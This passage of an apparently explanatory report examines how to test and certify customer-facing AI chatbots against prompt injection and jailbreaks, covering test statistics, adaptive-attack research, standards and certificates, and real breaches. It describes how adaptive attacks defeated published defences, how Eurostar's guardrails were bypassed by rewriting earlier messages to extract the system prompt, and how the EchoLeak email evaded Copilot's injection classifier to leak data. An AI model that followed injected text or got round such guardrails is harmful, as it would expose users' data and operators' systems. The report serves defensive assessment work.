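Suppose the grader misses 20 of those 100. If it then reports eight successes in 400 attempts, a better estimate is 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 successes, which raises the rate from 2% to 2.5%. The 95% interval moves from roughly 0.9–3.9% to 1.1–4.9%, and would be a little wider if it allowed for uncertainty in the grader's error rate. If the grader reports no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1.25% rather than 1%, and the tester would need about 375 attempts to get back to 1%.

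False alarms inflate the measured success rate of attacks, but they are easy to remove. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would add about four successes to 400 attempts, and a person can read every flagged answer in a few minutes. It therefore makes sense to set the grader to flag too much rather than too little.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

The arithmetic so far applies only to attacks like those in the tester's set, and an attacker can use others. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a fixed prompt never adjusts to a defence, while an attacker who reads the replies can learn where the defence fails. Attacks built from known templates are also easy to filter, according to *Climbing the Hill* (2026), so a developer can block the published examples without fixing the underlying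 weakness.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. An automated attacker proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text, often many times. Attack success rates then rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Two of the defences add wording or markers that help the model focus on the user's real request. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained by its developers to resist injection, known attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted attacks 96%. Of four filters that try to detect hostile text, three let through more than 90% of it and the fourth let through 71%.

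These percentages count test cases that the attacker eventually broke, so they aren't comparable with a success rate per attempt. The researchers also gave the attacker advantages such as plenty of computing power and, for the filters, the filter's confidence score, which someone posting reviews on the retailer's site would not see. But human attackers with limited information succeeded too. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%.

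Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which can stop unsophisticated attacks. This could help the retailer, because many of its 200 hostile conversations may come from people who copy a phrase from a website. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of test prompts is evidence that the chatbot can resist attacks from those people.

A test can also find no successful attacks because the attacker is weak. *Climbing the Hill* reports that some methods for training an automated attacker found no successful attacks on leading models, although people have found many. Before trusting a clean result, the tester should run the same attacks on an older model or a copy of the bot with its defences switched off. If the attacks fail there too, the clean result is not evidence that the defences work.

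A reasonable way to test a bot with tools is to use a fixed set of attacks for routine comparison and give a skilled person several days to break the bot. That person should know the system prompt and the defences. The report should give the number of tries or hours before the first success, because a buyer learns more from "no success in three days by two experienced testers" than from "passed".

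### Success rates in recent models

Much of the best evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with government institutes and model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the model would read, such as an email or a web page. An attempt succeeded if the model took a harmful action and, in most scenarios, did not reveal it in its final reply. Code checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

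Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the scenarios closest to the retailer's bot, where the model called tools, the average was 4.8%. The researchers give a 95% interval of 4.7% to 5.0%, but such a narrow interval is reliable only if the attempts are independent. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and some of the attacks were nearly identical.

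The competition was easier for attackers than real life in one respect, because they could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. Someone who plants an attack in a review has to guess. Two scoring choices lowered the success rates. The first was to count an attack only if the bot concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. A parcel sent to the wrong address is lost even if the bot mentions the change.

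The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could look at the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Both figures are correct, but a supplier could quote the lower one to make its system look safer, so a test report has to state what it counted as an attempt.

Although only one attempt in 200 worked against Claude Opus 4.5, attackers still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again. For the retailer, 200 hostile conversations with different wordings would produce about two bad refunds at a 1% success rate, worth 100 euros. If one attacker shares a message that works half the time, the same number of conversations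 would produce 100 bad refunds, worth 5,000 euros. The limits per customer and per day then matter more than the original success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues also show that the source of a test set can affect the result. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who collects attacks from weak models could therefore find that none succeed against a strong model, without having tested it seriously.

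The models in the competition came out in 2025 or earlier, and some of their successors are more resistant. In the reruns, 16% of the collected attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The retailer could ask its model provider for the latest results, though these would not cover the retailer's own prompt, reviews and tools.

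Attacks that unfold over several messages need their own tests. Cisco tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. The rate fell for some other models, in one case by about 35 percentage points, so a tester cannot estimate one rate from the other.

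Another approach is to measure the attacker's costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what it would cost to reliably get models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cheapest route cost $24, while two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no general weakness of this kind below an estimated $14,000. These figures are for jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety rules, so they do not carry over to hostile reviews. The retailer can still use the idea, because few people would spend 500 euros to get a 50-euro refund if the attack worked only once.

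### What the published documents ask for

OWASP's AI Testing Guide is the most direct companion to its verification standard. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* describes it as a structured method for testing the application, model, data and infrastructure, and dates version 1.0 to November 2025. The guide has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. If a supplier says it followed the guide, a buyer can ask for both results, since a test of the chat window alone would miss prompt injection in the reviews. OWASP lists the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work, so a contract should name the version.

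Other documents give numbers. Besides its starter kit, IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains a draft test of resistance to jailbreaks from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025).

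| Document or service | What it measures | Size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA starter kit | Five risks, including direct and indirect prompt injection | 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic, 100–200 for a wider one | Set by each organisation |
| Litmus | Unsafe or inappropriate answers from government applications | 1,600 prompts | 95% safe by default, adjustable |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, draft 0.5 | How much harmful content increases under jailbreak attacks | Baseline of 1,200 prompts for text models | Set by each organisation |
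| GB/T 45654-2025 | Prohibited or harmful content, and refusals | At least 1,000 content questions and 300 from each of two refusal banks | 90% acceptable content, at least 95% correct refusals, at most 5% wrong refusals |

IMDA's advice fits the retailer best because it covers whole applications and both kinds of injection. It recommends repeating tests and reporting the average, best and worst scores. But the suggested sample sizes are small for security testing. If no attacks succeed in 50 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is still 5.8%, and with 200 prompts it is 1.5%. IMDA describes these sizes as good practice rather than fixed requirements, and advises more work on unusual cases where the risk is higher.

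In the kit, IMDA wrongly states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. With 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only about 63%. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

Litmus's default pass mark of 95% is too lenient for a refund tool, because it allows 80 unsafe answers in a test of 1,600 prompts. IMDA explains that most users are harmless and that no application can stop every creative attack. But it recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where even a single failure requires investigation whatever the overall score. Some tools reduce results to a grade. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows one that uses a language model as the judge and awards a rating from A to E. A buyer should ask for the counts used to calculate the grade.

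The MLCommons benchmark subtracts a model's share of safe answers under attack from its share without an attack. Goel and colleagues call the difference the Resilience Gap and suggest that organisations set a maximum before release. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack. The gap can mislead on its own, because a model that falls from 70% to 68% safe answers has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 94%, but is much less safe. The draft benchmark uses only publicly known attacks, single messages and attacks that come from the user, so it would not cover an attack placed in a review that the chatbot reads.

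China's standard has the firmest numbers, but they concern what the bot says, not whether an attacker can control it. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 content questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting separatism to discrimination and infringing privacy. They also need two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the bot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The suggested method is to test with samples from these banks, and providers should update the banks at least monthly. The standard itself requires the 90% pass mark for content, while the refusal figures appear in an appendix of reference methods.

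The Standardization Administration of China requires continuous monitoring of inputs to prevent injection and other malicious attacks. But the suggested check is to review documents and monitoring records, so a service could pass without anyone attempting an injection. The Chinese word in the title can mean either "safety" or "security", so it is easy to mistake the 90% for a measure of resistance to attack.

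### For and against numerical thresholds

The ETSI baseline has no pass mark, so a retailer whose bot fails a quarter of its tests can accept the risk and launch. A numerical limit would let an assessor fail that bot. It would also give buyers a figure to compare and make it harder for suppliers to describe any result as "robust". Attacks change quickly, but China's approach to content shows that a standard can keep its pass mark while providers update the test questions.

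The strongest evidence against a universal limit comes from the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Many would have met a 5% limit on the tests their developers chose because those tests were weak, but failed it badly under a stronger attack. Specifying a fixed set of attacks in the standard would not help for long, since developers could prepare for them.

Less obviously, a limit of zero failures rewards short tests over careful ones. If a bot's true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of getting through 50 independent attempts without a failure, but less than a 1% chance of getting through 1,000.

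Applying the limit to the 95% upper bound reverses that incentive. If the limit is 1%, 50 attempts are too few, because even zero successes leave a bound of 5.8%. With 1,000 attempts, a system can pass despite four successful attacks, since the bound is just over 0.9%. An operator could still hire a weak tester, so the standard would also have to set minimum test conditions, such as the entry points, what the attacker knows, whether the attacker may adapt, and how the tester checks the grader.

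The right limit depends on what the bot can do, so a sensible compromise is for the standard to set minimum conditions and require each operator to publish its forbidden results and limits before testing. IMDA recommends setting limits in advance but allows an organisation to relax them afterwards with proper justification, such as an added control. The report should then show both the original and relaxed limits, because otherwise readers cannot tell whether the operator changed them to fit the result.

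Rules that the back end enforces don't need a pass rate, because a single failure fails the test. The retailer can therefore combine strict checks of its tools with limits on what the model does, as in this invented example.

| Forbidden result | Limit agreed before the test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The back end pays a refund that breaks the rules | No failures in direct calls | 0 of 60 calls | Within the limit |
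| Hostile text changes a delivery address | Upper bound of 1% | 3 of 600 wordings, upper bound 1.3% | Over the limit |
| The bot repeats a false returns policy from a review | Upper bound of 5% | 6 of 300 wordings, upper bound 3.9% | Within the limit |

The address tool fails even though its measured rate is only 0.5%, because the test can't rule out a true rate of 1% or more. Adding wordings until the upper bound drops below 1% would make the bound unreliable, because the retailer would be stopping as soon as it got a passing result. It would do better to make customers confirm each new address on a separate page, then run a new test of a size agreed in advance and count the address changes that take effect. Until then, the verdict on withstanding adversarial attacks is "not met".

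## Declarations, certificates and reassessment after changes

A buyer who cannot test a bot has to rely on someone else's finding that it meets a standard. The operator may declare that the bot complies, hire a testing company or apply to a certification body. For some uses, the law prescribes an assessment. The evidence differs between these routes.

| Form | Who checks | What they examine | How long it lasts | What a buyer may infer |
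|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | The operator's own staff | Whatever the operator selects | No fixed term | The operator has made a claim, and a contract can hold it to that claim |
| Independent test report | A testing company, which the operator usually pays | One version of the bot, under agreed attacks | No fixed term, but it describes only that version | Attacks of the stated kinds succeeded at the stated rates |
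| Accredited certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Management records and interviews | Three years, with yearly audits | The organisation has a working system for managing AI within the certificate's scope |
| Assessment under the EU AI Act | The provider or a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has authorised | Quality management and technical documentation | At most four or five years for a notified body's certificate | The provider claims, or a notified body has found, that a high-risk system meets the Act |

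Only the test report necessarily involves attacking the bot, and the attacks tested may not be the ones the buyer cares about. BSI, for example, tests adapted language models for "quality, safety, and fitness for purpose", so a retailer would have to request evidence about prompt injection separately.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management of AI, not a particular bot. It is valid for three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors return every year for a surveillance audit, which takes a third as long as the initial audit, typically two to five days or more. They read documents and meet the people responsible for the controls.

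Accreditation means that a national authority has checked a certification body's competence and impartiality. A separate standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards), sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

The certificate that the Danish company Auditdata (2026) received in April illustrates what a buyer needs to check. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, but it may not be used to label products, processes or services. It also refers to a dated statement of applicability, which a buyer should request. The first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027, so a bot launched in May 2026 could run for about eleven months before the auditor returned.

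### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme for AI services, with a public registry of results. For Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire on how it implements the AI Controls Matrix. An automated service called Valid-AI-ted can score the answers and add a badge. Level 2 also requires a third-party audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both, or SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a service company's controls).

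In November 2025, STAR for AI Level 2 required ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. A company can now qualify by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead, so two companies at Level 2 may have had different audits. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026) requires the auditor, not the company, to submit the certification, which makes it harder for a company to list a certificate that its auditor would not support.

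Early participants include companies whose products a retailer might use. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk, and reports that Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch.

The questionnaires may be more useful to a retailer than the badges, because the registry publishes them. A small customer that cannot get a model company to answer its questions may find some of the answers in them. But a good Valid-AI-ted score is a judgement on those written answers, not evidence that anyone has tried to attack the product.

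### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is closer to what the buyer of a bot with tools needs, because it certifies AI agents and includes attack tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Certification lasts 12 months (Fin, *AIUC-1 Certification*) and requires quarterly red-teaming and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to the standard and lets certified companies display their certification in the STAR registry.

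Sensiba, one of the auditors, says that an accredited auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. A buyer should ask how many of those prompts targeted the tool that could do the most damage, because thousands of prompts about offensive language would reveal little about how safely an agent issues refunds.

In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence includes the settings that control which tools the agent may use, transaction limits, records of tool calls and a test that attempts forbidden actions. Human approval is an optional supplemental control. The retailer's bot could therefore gain the certificate while paying small refunds automatically,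 but it would fail a strict reading of the approval requirement in the AISVS draft.

The main criticism concerns independence. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the company seeking certification chooses among them. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's team helps companies find and close gaps before the audit, so AIUC may test fixes it recommended.

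AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents failed. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test thoroughly for failures that lead to large claims, but a weaker one to test for uninsured harm or small losses, such as a few dozen misdirected parcels. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which governs SOC 2, has become AIUC's partner. The partnership brings in an established professional body but does not by itself separate AIUC's roles.

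The scheme is still growing. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. Two weeks later, the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to gain the certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

The standard does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent to submit. If it certifies only its question-answering bot, a buyer learns nothing about the bot that pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

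### What the AI Act requires

No regulator has to approve the retailer's bot before launch. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and education, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider must involve a notified body if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. A buyer of a CV-sorting bot should therefore read its declaration of conformity as the provider's own claim.

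Oddly, how the hospital's bot is assessed can depend on why it is high-risk. The provider can assess it alone if it is high-risk because it triages emergency patients. If it is high-risk as a medical device, medical device law determines the procedure and an outside body takes part. A product is high-risk by this second route only if its sector's law already requires a third-party assessment. If that law allows self-assessment, adding an easily manipulated model does not make the product high-risk by this route.

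Jacobs and colleagues argue that this reliance on other product laws gives too little weight to risks specific to AI, and question whether some of the procedures suit AI systems at all. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors, but their criticism follows from the Act's text. The journal accepted the article in March 2026, before the Digital Omnibus amended the Act, so providers should check the current wording.

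### Which changes call for a new assessment

Any of these results can be out of date as soon as the bot changes. The ETSI baseline recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Neither makes it obvious what to do when someone edits a line of the system prompt.

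In its consultation response, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including those to the model, prompts, retrieval sources, tools, permissions and approval thresholds. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment if the operator can show which parts the change does not affect. This is fairly easy to show for back-end code but much harder for the model, because any part of the model's input can influence its reply.

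For the retailer, a full reassessment could repeat every attack test and review every applicable requirement, while a partial one could cover only what the change might affect.

| Change | Reassessment | Reason and scope |
|---|---|---|
| New model or new model supplier | Full | The old attack results describe a different model, and the supplier's terms may differ |
| New dated version of the same model | Partial | Repeat all attack tests, because resistance may have fallen. The back-end code has not changed |
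| New tool that can spend money or change records | Full | An injection that once caused only bad advice could now cause a loss |
| New tool that only reads data | Partial | Check its permissions and test for instructions hidden in its results |
| Higher refund limit | Partial | Test the new limit and reconsider the tolerated attack success rate, since each success costs more |
| New refund rules in the system prompt | Partial | Repeat attacks at every entry point, because the prompt affects every reply |
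| New greeting in the system prompt | None | Record the edit and run the automatic tests |
| New retrieval source that outsiders can write to | Partial | Test attacks through that source |
| More reviews of the kind already tested | None | The earlier tests assumed that reviewers could be hostile |
| Newly published attack on the model | Partial | Try the attack, even though the bot is the same |

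For retrieval, a thousand new reviews may matter less than one new page on which outside sellers answer customers' questions.

If the retailer changed its refund rules every week and each partial reassessment took two days, testing every edit separately would take 104 days a year. Grouping the edits into one monthly release would reduce that to 24. Small changes can add up, so a yearly full reassessment is still sensible. This approach fails if the back end requests the "latest" model, because the model can then change between releases without being reassessed.

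### Continuous auditing under TS 104 008

A risky change can go unexamined for months when audits are yearly and tests are quarterly. ETSI's specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes how software can shorten that delay by collecting the evidence and updating the conformity verdict.

The operator first gathers the requirements that apply to the system. It groups them under broad qualities such as privacy or cybersecurity, identifies the risks to each quality, and writes a measurable requirement for each risk it wants to reduce. Every requirement needs a testing frequency and at least one metric with a defined unit, and the operator must justify any pass mark based on the system's intended use. The operator then documents how software will take the measurement and puts all of this into a machine-readable file that configures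 the automatic assessment.

ETSI's example is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. A scanner looks for names, email addresses and telephone numbers once a week and whenever the team deploys a new version. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which the scanner detects such data, with a limit of 0.5%. The operator keeps the evidence for 180 days. In the sample report, the result is 0.3% and the assistant is "conformant".

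A new assessment can start on a schedule, after a system update, or in response to an event such as declining performance or a security anomaly. If a result exceeds its limit, the operator must revoke or adjust the conformity status. In another of ETSI's examples, a sales forecasting system exceeds a limit for three days in a row, so its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)" and repairs are due eight days later.

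An operator can use the results for its own declaration or give an outside assessor access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", in which a certification body's software monitors the evidence and can trigger a renewal or revocation. A supplier can publish its own status in a form that customers' systems can read. This would help the retailer track the status of its model supplier, but only if the supplier chose to publish it.

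### What software can measure continuously

In the support assistant example, the requirement allows no personal data in replies, but the limit allows it in 0.5% of them. If the retailer's bot sent one reply in each of its 40,000 monthly conversations, 200 replies a month could contain personal data and the bot would still be "conformant". ETSI justifies the limit on the grounds that scanners raise false alarms, but a person could read 200 flagged replies in an afternoon.

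The sample report also gives no margin of error. If the 0.3% came from 3 detections in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.8%, which is over the limit. With 12 in 4,000, it would be just under 0.5%. ETSI requires operators to identify sources of uncertainty but only recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variation.

Resistance to prompt injection is harder to monitor. Live logs show only the attacks that a person or tool recognises, so a month without alerts may mean that there were no attacks or that nobody noticed them. The retailer could attack a copy of the bot every night with 300 new wordings. But if the true success rate were a steady 0.1%, at least one attack would succeed on about 26% of nights. If any success led to revocation, the bot would lose its status about eight times a month without having changed. Combining several weeks of results would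 reduce the noise but delay the response to a real decline. Automated attacks also would not replace a skilled tester.

A more serious weakness of TS 104 008 is that a risk the operator accepts is "not part of the assessment". The retailer could accept the risk of indirect prompt injection, leave it out of the measurements and keep its "conformant" status. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks along with the status.

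In its announcement of the specification, ETSI said the method lets providers and auditors detect non-conformities "in real time". That is realistic for facts software can check directly, such as which model version the back end requests and how much the bot has refunded today. The retailer could publish a continuously updated status for those facts and report its attack tests separately.

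## What the standards would have caught in real chatbot breaches

A certificate or a continuously updated status helps a buyer only if it covers the things that go wrong. This section checks the ETSI baseline (EN 304 223), AISVS used together with ASVS, and ISO/IEC 27001 against seven failures from 2025 and 2026. The same three questions apply to each failure. Does a requirement cover it? Would the wording force an assessor who knew the facts to record "not met"? Would an assessor have looked there during an ordinary assessment?

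"Ordinary" means something different for each option. For the baseline, it means documents, interviews and a short test of the bot. For the OWASP standards, it means a hands-on test of the application at Level 2, and for ISO/IEC 27001, an audit of management records, with samples.

### Passwords, stolen tokens and open storage

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a site where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia, made by Paradox.ai. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, examined the site for a few hours in 2025. Their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), describes two flaws. A login page for Paradox.ai staff accepted "123456" as both username and password, which let them into a test restaurant's account. From there, they could open any applicant's record, because the back end didn't check which restaurant the record belonged to.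 They had also tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, apparently because the bot chose from preset replies.

The researchers put the number of applicants at more than 64 million. Their own test application had a record number of about 64,185,742, so the figure may count applications rather than people. Paradox.ai said the researchers viewed only five chats with candidates' information and no other outsider had used the account, according to Krebs on Security (2025). McDonald's said the problem was resolved the same day, as Communications of the ACM reported. According to the researchers' timeline, the password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that the problem was fully fixed.

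Provision 5.2.1-4 of the baseline requires organisations to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access, so an assessor who knew about either flaw would have to record a failure. But ETSI's examples are training and test data, and an assessor who concentrates on the model might never open the staff login page. The provision on decommissioning would not have helped either, because it applies when an organisation decides to retire a system, and nobody had decided anything about a test account that had been idle since 2019.

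Paradox.ai would have failed the provision on vulnerability disclosure, and a check would have shown this within minutes. The researchers found no public contact for reporting flaws and had to email people at random. This failure would not have revealed the password, but it would have given a buyer a reason to look more closely.

ASVS fits the case best, since testers of web applications routinely try to open one customer's record from another's account. But Paradox.ai's annual penetration tests had missed the test account. In February 2019, the company announced that it had passed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits. It told Krebs on Security that it did not hold its contractors to its internal security standards at the time. An auditor can find that a company's password rules work well and still miss accounts the rules don't cover.

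The second case affected companies that used Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, on their websites. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of investigators the company hired. An intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where its developers keep code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' OAuth tokens, which let one program use another without a password.

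In August, the intruder used these tokens to export data from the customers' Salesforce systems, where many companies keep sales and support records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find passwords and keys for further attacks. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. One was Cloudflare (2025). The intruder took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, and Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft six days later. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all.

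The thieves did not need to manipulate the bot's model, and a customer that checked Salesloft's compliance documents would have found them in order. Salesloft's *Security & Compliance*, a company page from before the thefts, said that yearly SOC 2 examinations covered Drift and that auditors recertified the company's security programme under ISO 27001 every year.

Provision 5.1.2-6 of the baseline, on permissions, would have helped these customers more. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company. An assessor could have asked why a contact widget needed to export the text of every support case. But if the operator had a good answer, the provision would not have produced a finding, and the theft would have gone ahead.

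AISVS requires agents to replace their credentials on a schedule, but sets no interval. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services every week. The intrusion into Cloudflare's Salesforce system lasted less than five days, so even a weekly schedule might not have interrupted it. An intruder who was still inside Drift's systems could also have taken the new tokens.

Monitoring, which the baseline only recommends, would have had a better chance of catching the breach. At Cloudflare, the intruder deleted the export job to hide the theft, but staff later reconstructed it from the remaining logs. The export took three minutes, too short for a person to react, so an operator would have needed an automatic alert or block on large exports to limit the damage.

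In the simplest case, from October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that a storage area belonging to the AI company 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files (22.7 terabytes). According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, and nobody has confirmed any malicious access. Some logs came from customer support for sex dolls. The files also included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026).

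All three options cover open storage and leave an assessor little room to excuse it, but finding it can be difficult. A tester who works through the chat window will not see where the logs go, and an auditor may sample a different storage area. An assessor who traces the bot's data flows and asks where every log is stored has a good chance of finding it.

### Text from the model that a browser runs

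In August 2025, Cybernews reported that a single 400-character message to Lenovo's support bot, Lena, could be used to attack the company's own staff. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) explains that the message made the bot produce code that a browser would run. The code could steal session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. According to a copy of the Cybernews report in the AI Incident Database, the code ran again in a support agent's browser once the bot handed over the conversation. An attacker could then have entered the support platform as that agent.

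Cybernews reported the flaw to Lenovo, which fixed it. CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo's "People-Pleasing" AI Chatbot* says it is unclear whether attackers had already exploited it, so there is no count of victims.

This case exposes a gap in the baseline. Developers, operators and data custodians "shall" clean data and inputs, but no provision requires anyone to clean the model's output before a browser displays it. An assessor would have to rely on the general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. An assessor using ASVS would enter a harmless script in the chat, which takes a few minutes. ISO/IEC 27001 includes controls on secure coding, but its auditors rarely run this kind of test.

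Eurostar's website bot had a similar flaw and three others. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes the findings of Ross Donald, a tester at the security company Pen Test Partners. The browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every message, but the server checked only the newest message against its guardrails. A user could therefore get past the guardrails by rewriting earlier messages, and make the bot reveal its system prompt. The page also displayed the bot's HTML (web page code) without cleaning it, and the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

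Donald reached no other customer's data. Eurostar said the bot had no connection to customer accounts, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. A developer of testing tools who writes as mldangelo argues that the unsanitized HTML was the only real vulnerability and that the other findings would suit an internal review better than a public disclosure.

That is a reasonable view of the harm at the time, but an assessor should still record the guardrail flaw, because Eurostar relied on a control that any user could switch off by editing their own messages. If Eurostar had later given the bot access to bookings, as Donald feared operators would, the same flaw could have exposed customers. A tester working from AISVS and ASVS would probably have found it, because checking that the server enforces its own rules is standard practice. An assessor using the baseline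 might have passed the guardrails based on their documentation.

The baseline also requires organisations to both "implement and publish" a disclosure policy. Eurostar had published one, but Donald's report of June 2025 went unanswered for weeks. Eurostar then said it had no record of the report, because it had since outsourced its disclosure scheme. At one point, it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. An assessor who only looked for the policy on the website would have passed Eurostar, but sending a test report might have revealed that nobody replied.

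### An email that could make Copilot leak data

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended much more on how language models work. Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could make Copilot send out private data by sending one crafted email, without the recipient clicking anything. The attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions and its protection against suspicious links.

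The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers took no user data.

An assessor with a checklist would probably have passed Copilot, because it had a filter for indirect prompt injection and a control on links, the defences that the spring draft of AISVS and ETSI's guide would have them look for. An assessor could fail it under the baseline's general requirement to withstand attacks, but every current chatbot would fail on that reading. Only a skilled tester who adapted the attack to both defences would have had a good chance of finding the flaw.

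The risk was easier to see in the design. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An assessor can check a data flow diagram for this combination without devising any attacks. The retailer's bot has it if it reads customer reviews, can look up orders and can display images from any address. Blocking outside images would remove one way to send data out.

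None of the three options forbids the combination, although a good threat model should identify it. A company that rents an assistant such as Copilot has a further problem, because the supplier controls the filter and the links. The customer can still limit which documents the assistant may read, and an assessor can cite the baseline's provision on permissions when asking about those limits.

### A transcript feature that sent phishing emails

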